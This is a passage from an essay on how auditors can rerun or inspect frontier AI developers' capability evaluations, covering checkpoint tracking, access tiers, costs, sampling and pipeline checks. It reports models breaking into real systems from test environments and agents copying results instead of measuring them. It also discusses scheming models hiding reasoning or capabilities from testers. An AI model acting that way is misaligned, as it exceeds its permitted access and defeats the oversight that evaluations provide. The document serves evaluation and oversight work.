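| Launch candidate with filters off | The weights may be final, but no separate program blocks requests or answers | What the model can do on tasks it doesn't refuse |
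| Public product | None | What an ordinary customer can do |

### Which checkpoints outside testers have received

Outside testers often work on versions that the public never uses. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says that assessors of o3 received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, and that it reports outside findings in documents such as the o3 system card where possible and relevant. For the GPT-5.6 Sol system card, Apollo Research compared that model with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models, according to its *Scheming research*. One system card can therefore contain scores from several checkpoints, and the auditor has to find out which checkpoint produced each score.

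Some tested models may have no public version. For its early-2026 risk report, METR asked for each company's most capable internal model at the time and did not tie the work to any release.

Giving evaluators more time can increase the mismatch between the model they test and the one released. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. But a model can change a lot in the 20 business days before release, so evaluators who start early enough to be thorough may test a version quite unlike the final one. A sensible compromise might be to do most of the work early and repeat a small part of it on the launch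 version.

### Why the public product may measure refusals

If the developer no longer offers the March checkpoint, the public product may not be a reliable substitute. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards can hide the most a model can do, and that request limits may prevent the auditor from collecting enough attempts.

Suppose the developer got its 38% from a helpful-only version of the model, and the public product refuses 300 of the auditor's 500 attempts. If the model succeeds in 38% of the other 200, it scores 76 out of 500, or about 15%. The auditor has mostly measured how often the product refuses, and has learned little about whether 38% was accurate.

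Dividing the 76 successes by the 200 attempts without a refusal gives 38% again, but this works only if refusals are unrelated to difficulty. The product may well refuse the most aggressive tasks most often, and those may also be the hardest. A filter can also stop an attempt after the model has done most of the work.

The helpful-only version avoids the refusals, but its weights differ from the released model's. The developer could check how much this matters by giving both versions tasks that neither would refuse, such as difficult but harmless programming problems. Similar scores would make it more plausible that the helpful-only result applies to the released model, but wouldn't prove that the two are equally good at hacking.

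### What has to survive besides the weights

A developer that has kept the right weights may still be unable to repeat its own evaluation. These are the parts it would need:

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The auditor tests another checkpoint |
| Inference code | Different rounding or sampling changes the outputs |
| System prompt | The model gets different standing instructions |
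| Harness version | The model has other tools, or loses its earlier work sooner |
| Task set | Someone has corrected or removed tasks since the original run |
| Container images (packaged copies of each task's software) | A newer version of a target program no longer has the flaw the model should exploit |
| Outside services | A website or package registry has changed or closed |
| Scorer model | Its replacement grades borderline attempts differently |

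Outside services are probably the hardest part to preserve, because the developer doesn't control them and may not even know that its evaluation uses them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes security company Irregular's test environment, which was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't. OpenAI's model had been told it had no internet access. A fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real site.

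Irregular has since fixed the problem. An auditor who reran the evaluation now would use a different environment, and restoring the original would put real systems at risk again. In such a case the auditor can use the old transcripts to identify which attempts used the open connection, but shouldn't try to repeat them.

The same commentary recommends recording the version and configuration of every evaluation, so that when someone finds a fault months later, the evaluator can tell which runs it affected. Anthropic had to review more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs this summer and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems.

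### METR's two figures for Claude Opus 4.5

An evaluation result can change when the tasks and software change. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its old tasks, and 5 hours 20 minutes on its revised January 2026 tasks with new evaluation software.

The increase is about 11%. If a developer's policy had set a threshold at five hours, the model would have been below it in the old evaluation and above it in the new one. An auditor with only the new tasks and software could easily mistake the difference for an error in the original record.

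The change is small compared with the uncertainty in the first estimate, which had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But that interval isn't a suitable tolerance for comparing the two estimates, because it largely reflects how few long tasks METR had, and the two collections share many tasks.

An auditor who still had both task collections and both sets of software could separate the causes by running the same checkpoint in all four combinations. If the old tasks gave about 4 hours 49 minutes with either software, the new tasks would explain the increase. Developers should therefore keep the old version of an evaluation as long as a decision depends on its results, even if the new version is better.

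### How long developers keep the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its later constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should behave, allows exceptions in extreme cases such as a legal requirement.

This is useful to an auditor, but Anthropic made the commitment partly out of concern for the models' possible interests and for users who value older models. It doesn't clearly cover an early checkpoint that Anthropic tested and then trained further, though a recorded result may have come from that checkpoint. It also doesn't include keeping the harness or inference code, or letting outsiders use the stored weights. If a company fails or sells its assets, there may be nobody responsible for the weights.

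Storing a model is fairly easy, since one with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes. Keeping it ready to run is much harder, because the old inference code may not work on newer processors. Stored helpful-only versions also need protection from theft, so a developer has a legitimate reason not to keep them forever. The auditor and the developer could agree on a fixed retention period that ends only after the audit and any dispute about it are over.

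### Tying a result to a checkpoint

The auditor also needs to know that the stored checkpoint is the one that was tested. A cryptographic hash function can help check this by turning a file of any size into a short string. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing anything in the file almost certainly changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string.

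A developer could use this as follows:

1. Before the evaluation starts, the developer calculates the hashes h₁ to h₈ of the eight parts in the table above. For an outside service, it hashes the recorded replies or a description of the service.
2. It joins them in a fixed order and hashes the result: H = SHA-256(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ h₈).
3. It gives H to the auditor, who notes the date.
4. When the auditor returns, the developer produces the parts, and the auditor repeats the calculation.

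The hash of a weights file reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the developer can hand it over without exposing them. The date of registration matters because a developer that waited for the scores could test several checkpoints and register only the one that scored lowest.

If H matches, the developer still has the files it registered in March, but it may not have used them in the 500 attempts. To test whether it did, the auditor could replay a few attempts exactly, or check whether the checkpoint gives the recorded tokens a high probability. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because saving the same weights in another number format, or splitting them into different files, changes the hash with little or no effect on what the model can do.

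### Testing what an interface serves

An auditor who reaches the model only through an API can't hash its weights. The auditor can instead compare the outputs statistically with outputs from a trusted copy. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin do this with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

For a given prompt, x and x′ are two independent responses from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the interface, k measures how similar two responses are, and E is the average. If both sources serve the same model with the same settings, responses from different sources are on average as similar as responses from the same source, and the result is zero.

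For example, suppose two trusted responses match on 60% of their characters on average, as do two responses from the interface, but a trusted response and one from the interface match on only 45%. The formula gives 0.60 + 0.60 − 0.90 = 0.30. To test whether chance could explain this result, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels on the responses and recalculates the value. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the sources probably differ.

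Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% to detect a range of changes to a model, using an average of ten samples per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 had different output distributions from Meta's released weights.

Llama's weights are public, so Gao and colleagues could make their own trusted copy. With a closed model, the auditor could use the stored transcripts as the reference instead. The transcripts from the hacking evaluation include 500 first responses, five to each prompt, which the model wrote before any tool had replied. The auditor could collect new first responses to the same prompts and compare the two sets without worrying about changes in the environment.

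The transcripts are a fair reference only if the auditor trusts them. A significant difference could also come from a changed system prompt or number format. Finding no difference is reassuring only for the prompts tested, and a test with five samples per prompt might miss a small change in the weights.

### Levels of access

Because "access" can mean anything from a customer account to the weights themselves, Charnock and colleagues propose a common scale for evaluators of dangerous capabilities. They separate access to the model, information about it and the time available, and define three levels:

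- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. Grey-box methods include viewing token probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. This might suit a model with a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine and change the model's internal workings. This might suit a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

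An auditor rerunning an evaluation needs roughly AL1 access to the model and AL3 information about the evaluation. In this scheme, black-box access is enough for an ordinary rerun because it can include earlier checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the option to switch off filters. Of the information needed, system prompts count as minimal disclosure, sampling settings as substantial, and the construction of the harness and full internal evaluation reports as comprehensive. Grey-box access would help with extra checks, such as finding the probability of each recorded token.

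Charnock and colleagues also argue for stable access, meaning that evaluators can keep using a model version after the developer has replaced it. This allows independent replication and makes it harder for a developer to publish only its most favourable runs.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version in a cyberattack, and token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with controls used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator does, and work on the developer's premises. They acknowledge that these measures take staff time, which developers may not have to spare.

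### Apollo Research's case against testing only the final checkpoint

A scheming model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo Research argues that such a model escapes detection only if it avoids giving itself away and its reasoning is too hard for people to understand. A model might show suspicious reasoning halfway through training and hide it by the end, so testers who see only the last checkpoint would miss it. Apollo thinks scheming is likely easier to detect during training, but is "very uncertain" about this.

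The argument is about what models tend to do, but it could also apply to capability. If a February checkpoint had scored 55% on the hacking tasks and the final one scored 38%, the auditor should ask why. Later training may have damaged a skill, taught the model to refuse or, in the worst case, taught it to hide what it can do. The auditor couldn't tell which of these had happened by rerunning the evaluation on the final checkpoint.

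Apollo describes two ways to test intermediate checkpoints. The evaluator can send its tests to the developer, which runs them and returns the transcripts, or it can query the checkpoints itself through an API. Apollo prefers the second because the evaluator can follow up on surprising answers. The second is also much closer to reperformance, since in the first the developer's staff run the tests. Either kind of testing can happen while training continues, so Apollo doesn't expect it to delay releases.

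Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) calls for evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. It points out that serious incidents can happen inside a company long before release, and that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, not only on the model.

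Apollo has an interest in this argument because it intends to sell or otherwise provide this kind of assessment. Still, it is hard to dispute its basic point that a score from one checkpoint is weak evidence about the others.

### What OpenAI's assessors may see

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company introduced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers them some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, evaluation data, documentation and conversations with the staff responsible. These are most of what an auditor would need to rerun an evaluation.

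But OpenAI agreed to each assessment for a particular purpose, and none of them is a rerun of its capability evaluations. The newsletter thezvi quotes the main terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. It can sample relevant checkpoints and read transcripts from training and evaluation.
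- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. It can also redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, though Apollo may explain how the redactions limit what readers can check.

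Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Auditors can never rely on inquiry alone, which makes this rule less restrictive for them, but an engineer's tip about a missing checkpoint might be impossible to confirm independently.

Critics object that this is far from the access an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact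 for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. thezvi welcomes the four projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

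OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's answer is reasonable for a pilot, but it doesn't address the objection that the company still decides which parts of its work outsiders can examine. An auditor working under the same terms could rerun an evaluation only if OpenAI had agreed to include it. The auditor would also need to prevent the evidence from changing during the audit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That is sensible for a security flaw,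 but if the fix changes the model, OpenAI should keep the unfixed version so that others can check the finding.

### Anthropic's tiers of access

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The top tier, which METR has, adds access similar to an employee's.

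With that access, METR's researchers should find it much easier to locate an old checkpoint and the accompanying code. The access excludes model architecture, so METR probably couldn't run a fully independent copy on its own machines. It could still rerun an evaluation on Anthropic's systems, where it can use the model without knowing how Anthropic built it.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest tier of access while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. If a rerun contradicted the report, SecureBio would need Anthropic's approval to publish that result.

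Anthropic is also working with Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks developers not to use evaluators with which they have other significant business. Accenture may do careful work, but an outsider would have more reason to trust a matching score from an evaluator with no such ties.

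## What a rerun costs, and which results to choose

An auditor who has the right checkpoint and permission to use it may still not be able to afford the rerun. The cost is:

C = (T × k × n × p) + E + S + W

T is the number of tasks, k the number of attempts per task, n the number of tokens per attempt, and p the average price per token. E is the cost of the machines and software the model works with, S is the cost of scoring, and W is staff time.

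An evaluation with 50 tasks and 10 attempts at each has 500 attempts. If each attempt uses two million tokens, at an illustrative price of $5 per million, the tokens cost $5,000 in total. At 100 million tokens per attempt, they cost $250,000. The auditor can't save money by lowering the token limit, because that might lower the score. The number of attempts needed depends on the tolerance.

### Caching, environments and scoring

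An agent normally rereads its whole transcript at every step. If it takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 20 million tokens, although the finished transcript has only 200,000. With caching, the provider keeps the text it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. At $5 per million tokens and an illustrative 90% discount on reused text, the attempt costs about $11 instead of $100. The auditor therefore has to ask whether the developer's figure of "two million tokens" counts text once or every time the model reads it.

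Some harnesses also store complete answers to earlier requests. The auditor has to switch this caching off, or the rerun may just return the developer's old outputs.

The other terms in the formula can be as large as the token cost. In MLE-bench, a model enters 75 machine-learning competitions, and one attempt at all 75 takes 1,800 GPU hours. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that the GPUs cost $2,700, out of a total of about $5,500. In PaperBench, which asks a model to reproduce 20 research papers, the attempts cost about $8,000 in model fees. Grading them costs $1,320 with a small model, but about $16,600 with a larger one.

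### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and FrontierMath Erdős

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents on public benchmarks. It reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. The average cost per evaluation ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 on the most expensive, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Also on that benchmark, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points.

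The $40,000 mostly paid for one attempt per task. Eight attempts per task would have cost about $320,000. The leaderboard has since grown to 29,923 attempts, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are still missing because agent evaluations are expensive.

Some of the cost was avoidable. Kapoor and colleagues paid for one set of runs, then found that the harness's example conversations included real test tasks and had to exclude the results. An auditor should read the harness before paying for a rerun.

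Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI says the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, close to the maximum of $20,400 for 68 attempts, because the failed attempts used up their budgets. An auditor checking a below-threshold claim should also expect mostly failures and plan to pay the full budget for nearly every attempt.

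Epoch AI also gave Astra extra attempts with larger budgets and varied setups. It spent over $220,000 across all attempts, and Astra solved five problems at least once. Astra solved one of them in all six attempts, each costing between $47 and $271. It made ten attempts at the three problems it had not solved in the benchmark run, and four succeeded. Each of those successes cost more than $300 and would have exceeded the original limit.

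A limit in dollars also causes a problem for later reruns, because token prices change. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. After such a cut, $300 buys five times as many tokens, so an auditor who kept the dollar limit would give the model a much larger budget. The auditor should instead convert the limit into tokens at the original prices.

### Who pays

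OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues free credits for testing its models, and METR also accepts free tokens from developers. This is convenient because a developer can probably supply its own model for less than the public price. But a developer that pays for the rerun could keep it too small to find anything. The developer and the auditor should agree on the number of attempts and tokens before the auditor sees any scores. An internal auditor may not be billed, but still has to compete with the company's researchers for computers.

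*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that developers, academics, auditors and journalists all pay separately for overlapping runs, and recommends sharing detailed results in a standard format. Shared transcripts would make rescoring much cheaper, but they can't replace a rerun.

### Falling prices and growing budgets

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. But the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of ability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, and thinks that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly might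 cost millions of dollars a year.

Auditors benefit less from falling prices than ordinary customers do, because much of the saving comes from switching to a newer, more efficient model, and a rerun must use the original checkpoint.

Token budgets are also growing. AISI used 2.5 million tokens per task for its earlier estimates of progress in hacking, and has since tested with 50 million and more than 100 million. It cites a software-engineering benchmark on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens. At $5 per million, a billion tokens cost $5,000, so 500 such attempts would cost $2.5 million. If an evaluation's token budget grows 20-fold while the price per token falls tenfold, the evaluation costs twice as much.

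AISI is working on ways to forecast a model's performance at high budgets from cheaper runs. Such a forecast could help an auditor decide which results are worth an expensive rerun, though it wouldn't itself be reperformance.

Using fewer tasks also reduces the cost of a rerun. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranked the agents in nearly the same order. Full scores were harder to predict than rankings. With the best selection method, scores on the subset explained 90% of the variation in full scores when the harness was familiar, but only 65% when it was new.

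Rankings are of little use to an auditor checking whether a score of 38% is accurate. The auditor can still compare the two runs on any tasks they repeat, because the developer's verdicts for those tasks are on file. To draw conclusions about the other tasks as well, the auditor should select tasks for the rerun at random instead of by difficulty.

### Time and experts

Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation times from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once, but running attempts in parallel doesn't shorten any single one. If an attempt can take 72 hours and the developer plans to release the model in a week, the auditor has time for two rounds at most, and a tool crash on the third day of a round would waste that round. Someone also has to read the transcripts before the release.

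The Frontier Model Forum says a rerun needs people who understand both AI systems and the risk in question, such as a security specialist for hacking or a biologist for biological weapons. It says few experts have both the specialist knowledge and skill in elicitation. Even a well-funded auditor might have to wait for one, or hire someone who helped design the original test.

### A laboratory trial with 153 people

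Some evaluations measure how much a model helps people, so repeating them means recruiting people again. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. All of them worked on five laboratory tasks that modelled steps in producing a virus.

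The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), but the difference was not significant. More people succeeded with AI than without it in four of the five individual tasks, and those with AI generally got further through the steps.

An auditor could not simply run this trial again:

- It took eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants attended 37 on average, which comes to more than 22,000 hours of paid time. At an illustrative $20 an hour, that is about $450,000 before any laboratory costs.
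- The original participants are no longer novices, so the auditor would need new ones. They would also probably have more experience with AI than people did in the summer of 2025.
- The AI help changed during the trial. Participants could switch between models from three developers, and got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when the developers released them in August. The auditor would need all the original models, without their safety classifiers, and would have to add the new ones on the same schedule.
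- The work needed a biosafety laboratory, safety training and approval from an ethics board. A board that approved the first trial might not accept the same risks just to check the result.

Even a perfect repetition of the trial might settle very little. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula for a one-sided 5% test, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. A second trial with 153 people that found six successes in one group and three in the other would neither confirm nor contradict the first.

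The auditor can still repeat parts of the work. An independent statistician assigned people to the two groups with a program that used a public source of random numbers, and the trial's registration specified in advance which numbers the program would use. With the list of participants, the auditor could rerun the program and check that everyone was in the right group.

### Hazards of running the test again

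A biological evaluation may involve restricted information or materials, and a hacking evaluation gives a capable model working attack tools. Every rerun creates more outputs that someone could steal or misuse. Extra copies of the tasks also make the answers more likely to leak into later models' training data.

A misconfigured evaluation can also let a model reach the systems of real organisations, as happened several times in 2026. Such cases were rare, but one wrong network setting can expose every attempt in an evaluation, so an auditor shouldn't treat the risk as fixed per run. A rerun on the auditor's own systems may carry more of this risk than one on the developer's, since the auditor has to build the isolation from scratch.

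Before the rerun, the auditor should have someone who didn't build the environment check its isolation, preferably with harmless tasks. The auditor and the developer also need to agree on who can stop the run and what happens to the outputs. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to prove they can handle sensitive access before they get it, which seems reasonable for this kind of test. The auditor should not do the rerun if nobody can make it safe.

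### Choosing which results to rerun

Suppose a developer's file contains 40 recorded results for a new model, and the auditor can afford to rerun 16. The *Thematic review* of audit sampling by the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, lists three ways to select items: test them all, pick specific ones, or take a sample. Combining the last two works best here.

The auditor could start by picking ten results deliberately. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A surprisingly low score, for instance, may indicate a broken tool. The auditor should also include any result the developer needed to justify the release, even if it looks unremarkable.

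Deliberate selection relies on the developer's own figures, which may be wrong. If the true score is 48% and the developer records 25%, the result won't look close to the threshold. A developer that knows how auditors choose could also take care over the results they are likely to pick and neglect the rest.

The auditor should therefore pick the other six at random from the remaining 30. Under an earlier version of the PCAOB's sampling standard, every item should have an opportunity to be selected, which here includes the expensive evaluations. If the auditor draws a $250,000 evaluation and replaces it with a $5,000 one, the sample supports conclusions only about cheap evaluations, and the expensive ones are likely to contain the longest and hardest tasks.

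The developer must hand over the complete list before the draw. The auditor could then use a public source of random numbers, as Hong and colleagues did, and announce in advance which future number will decide the selection. Neither side could influence or predict the draw.

### What the auditor can infer about the rest

The ten deliberately chosen results support conclusions only about themselves. The six random ones say something about all 30 in the group they came from. If m of those 30 results are wrong and a rerun always exposes a wrong result, the probability that the auditor finds none of them is:

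P = C(30 − m, 6) / C(30, 6)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 11 wrong results, P is 4.6%, and with ten it is 6.5%. If all six reruns match, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most ten of the 30 results are wrong. This is weak reassurance, since ten is a third of the group. With 15 random reruns instead of six, the limit would fall to three.

A small sample is more useful as a deterrent. A developer that falsified one of the 30 results would have a 20% chance of being caught, and one that falsified five would have a 70% chance.

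These figures are optimistic because a rerun does not expose every wrong result. PCAOB's *AS 2315* separates sampling risk, which shrinks as the sample grows, from nonsampling risk, which remains even if the auditor tests every item. A scorer bug that reappears in every rerun is a nonsampling risk, as is a tolerance so wide that a wrong score counts as a match.

If one of the six reruns doesn't match the reported result, the auditor should find out why before estimating how many other results are wrong. A typo may affect only one result, but a fault in a shared harness could affect every evaluation that used it. If the harness is at fault, checking those evaluations makes more sense than drawing another random sample.

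The sample also can't reveal a result missing from the list. If the developer ran a 41st evaluation, got a score above the threshold and left it off the list, the auditor could rerun all 40 others without learning about it. To find it, the auditor would have to compare the list with records the evaluation team doesn't control, such as the company's logs of computer use.

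## How to inspect an evaluation pipeline

A pipeline inspection examines the code, settings, logs, transcripts and controls that produced a recorded result. It usually needs far less computing power than a rerun. It can also reveal things a rerun never would, such as an earlier run that scored above the threshold but was missing from the file.

### Following one score backwards

The auditor starts with the published 38% and works back towards the model, one record at a time.

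| Record | What the auditor looks for | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | The same score and model in the public report, the internal file and the memo behind the release decision | The report gives 38% for the released model, but an earlier checkpoint got that score |
| Aggregation script | A calculation that uses all 500 grades and follows the policy's counting rule | One line of the script drops every attempt that took more than an hour |
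| Individual grades | One grade per attempt, with the time and the scorer's version | Someone changed 12 grades from pass to fail two days later and gave no reason |
| Transcripts | A complete transcript for every grade, with an ending that supports it | The model submitted the right answer, but the grade is a fail |
| Run settings | Logged requests that match the configuration file | The file allows two million tokens, but every long attempt stopped at 200,000 |
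| Code version | The exact version of the harness, with no unsaved changes | An engineer edited the harness on their own machine, and nobody kept the edit |
| Checkpoint hash | The same hash that the developer registered before the run | The settings ask for "latest", a name that pointed to another checkpoint that week |
| Access log | Who started the run, and who opened or changed its files afterwards | The log begins a week after the run |

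The timestamps on these records should also be consistent. If the aggregation script is newer than the grades, somebody may have chosen the counting rule after seeing the scores. A broken link means the auditor can't trace the score to the earlier records, though it doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

Wang and colleagues used a similar trace in the ReproBridge project, where AI agents reran experiments from machine-learning papers. A separate auditing agent traced each reported number back to an output file, a record of the run and the script that produced it. It used timestamps to check the order of events and hashes, where available, to check that the files matched the recorded ones. It could reject a number for five reasons: the rerunning agent had copied it instead of measuring it, used a different measuring tool, altered an input to the calculation, chosen what to report after seeing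 the results, or computed the wrong statistic.

When Gemini 3.8 Flash worked from the papers' original code, 869 of its results were close enough to count as matches, but the auditing agent rejected 173 of them. An auditor who compared only scores would have accepted all 173. These results came from AI agents with a 24-hour limit, not a developer's staff, so they are weak evidence of how often developers cut corners.

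### Walkthroughs and live runs

In a walkthrough, the auditor follows the work forwards instead, alongside the staff who do it. The PCAOB says the auditor should use the same documents and systems as the staff, and should stop at each important step to ask what the procedure requires. The questions should go beyond the single case in front of them. For the hacking evaluation, the auditor might ask:

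- What happens if a server fails after 300 attempts?
- Who decides whether to repeat an attempt?
- What did the team do the last time a score surprised them?

If two engineers answer the second question differently, there is probably no rule. Auditors can also use a walkthrough to judge whether the evaluation has a sensible design.

Watching a live run can show the auditor things that staff don't write down, such as someone looking at the scores after 50 tasks and restarting with different settings. The auditor can also copy the logs as the system writes them, which makes later changes easy to detect. Staff may be more careful when an auditor is in the room, so it helps to choose the run at short notice. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year to keep them unpredictable.

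### Reading a sample of transcripts

Nobody is likely to read 500 transcripts of up to two million tokens each, but a small random sample can reveal a serious scoring fault. The score would rise from 38% to 50% only if the scorer had wrongly failed at least 60 of the 310 unsuccessful attempts. In that case, an auditor who read 14 of the 310 at random would have about a 95% chance of reading at least one that was wrongly failed. The sample could easily miss a fault that affected only a few attempts, but such a fault wouldn't change the conclusion.

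This assumes that the reader can recognise a success, which may take a security specialist for a hacking task. An auditor who finds one wrong grade also won't know how many others there are, and would then have to read more transcripts or rescore the whole run. Recording why each attempt failed is also useful, for instance with METR's distinction between real and spurious failures, because a broken tool can make an attempt fail even when the "fail" grade is correct. The auditor should read some of the 190 successes too, in case the model cheated.

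### Testing the scorer with known answers

The auditor can test the scorer directly by giving it answers that are known to be right or wrong. A good set for the hacking tasks would include:

- correct answers in several formats, with and without a full stop or extra spaces
- near misses, such as the right string with one character changed
- empty answers and refusals
- answers that a model got by cheating, if the policy says these should fail

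The results also allow a rough correction of the score. Let s be the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts, f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, q the recorded success rate and p the true one. Then:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Suppose the auditor submits 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the scorer accepts 70 of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. The corrected score is the measured 38% divided by 70%, or about 54%, which is above the threshold. But with only 100 correct answers tested, the scorer's true acceptance rate for correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%, which puts the true score between 48% and 62%. The auditor should therefore have the developer fix the scorer and regrade the stored transcripts instead of reporting 54%.

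A test of the scorer works only if the test answers resemble the model's. If a bug affects only answers that end in a full stop, and none of the auditor's do, the scorer will pass every test. It is probably safest to take most of the test answers from real transcripts that people have already graded.

### Running a model of known ability

A known-answer test covers only the scorer. To test the whole pipeline, the auditor can replace the model with a simple program that replays a working solution to 40 of the 100 tasks and submits nonsense for the rest. The pipeline should report exactly 40%. If it reports 31%, something between the harness and the final calculation has lost nine successes. This test uses almost no tokens, and it also shows that those 40 tasks can be solved.

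A pipeline can fail without any error message. Wang and colleagues report that the released code for a project called SCIQL could finish normally and write a plausible table of results without having loaded any data. In another project, the code gave all 10,000 test images the same label. The model's average error, or loss, was 8.898 before a repair and 2.288 after it, close to the published 2.303. Having the published figure made the fault easier to spot. A new model's hacking score has no published figure to compare with, so the auditor could first run an older model whose score on the same tasks is well established.

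A normal score for the older model suggests that the tools and the scorer work. It doesn't show that the harness suits the new model, which may have learned to use different tools in training.

### Finding the runs nobody reported

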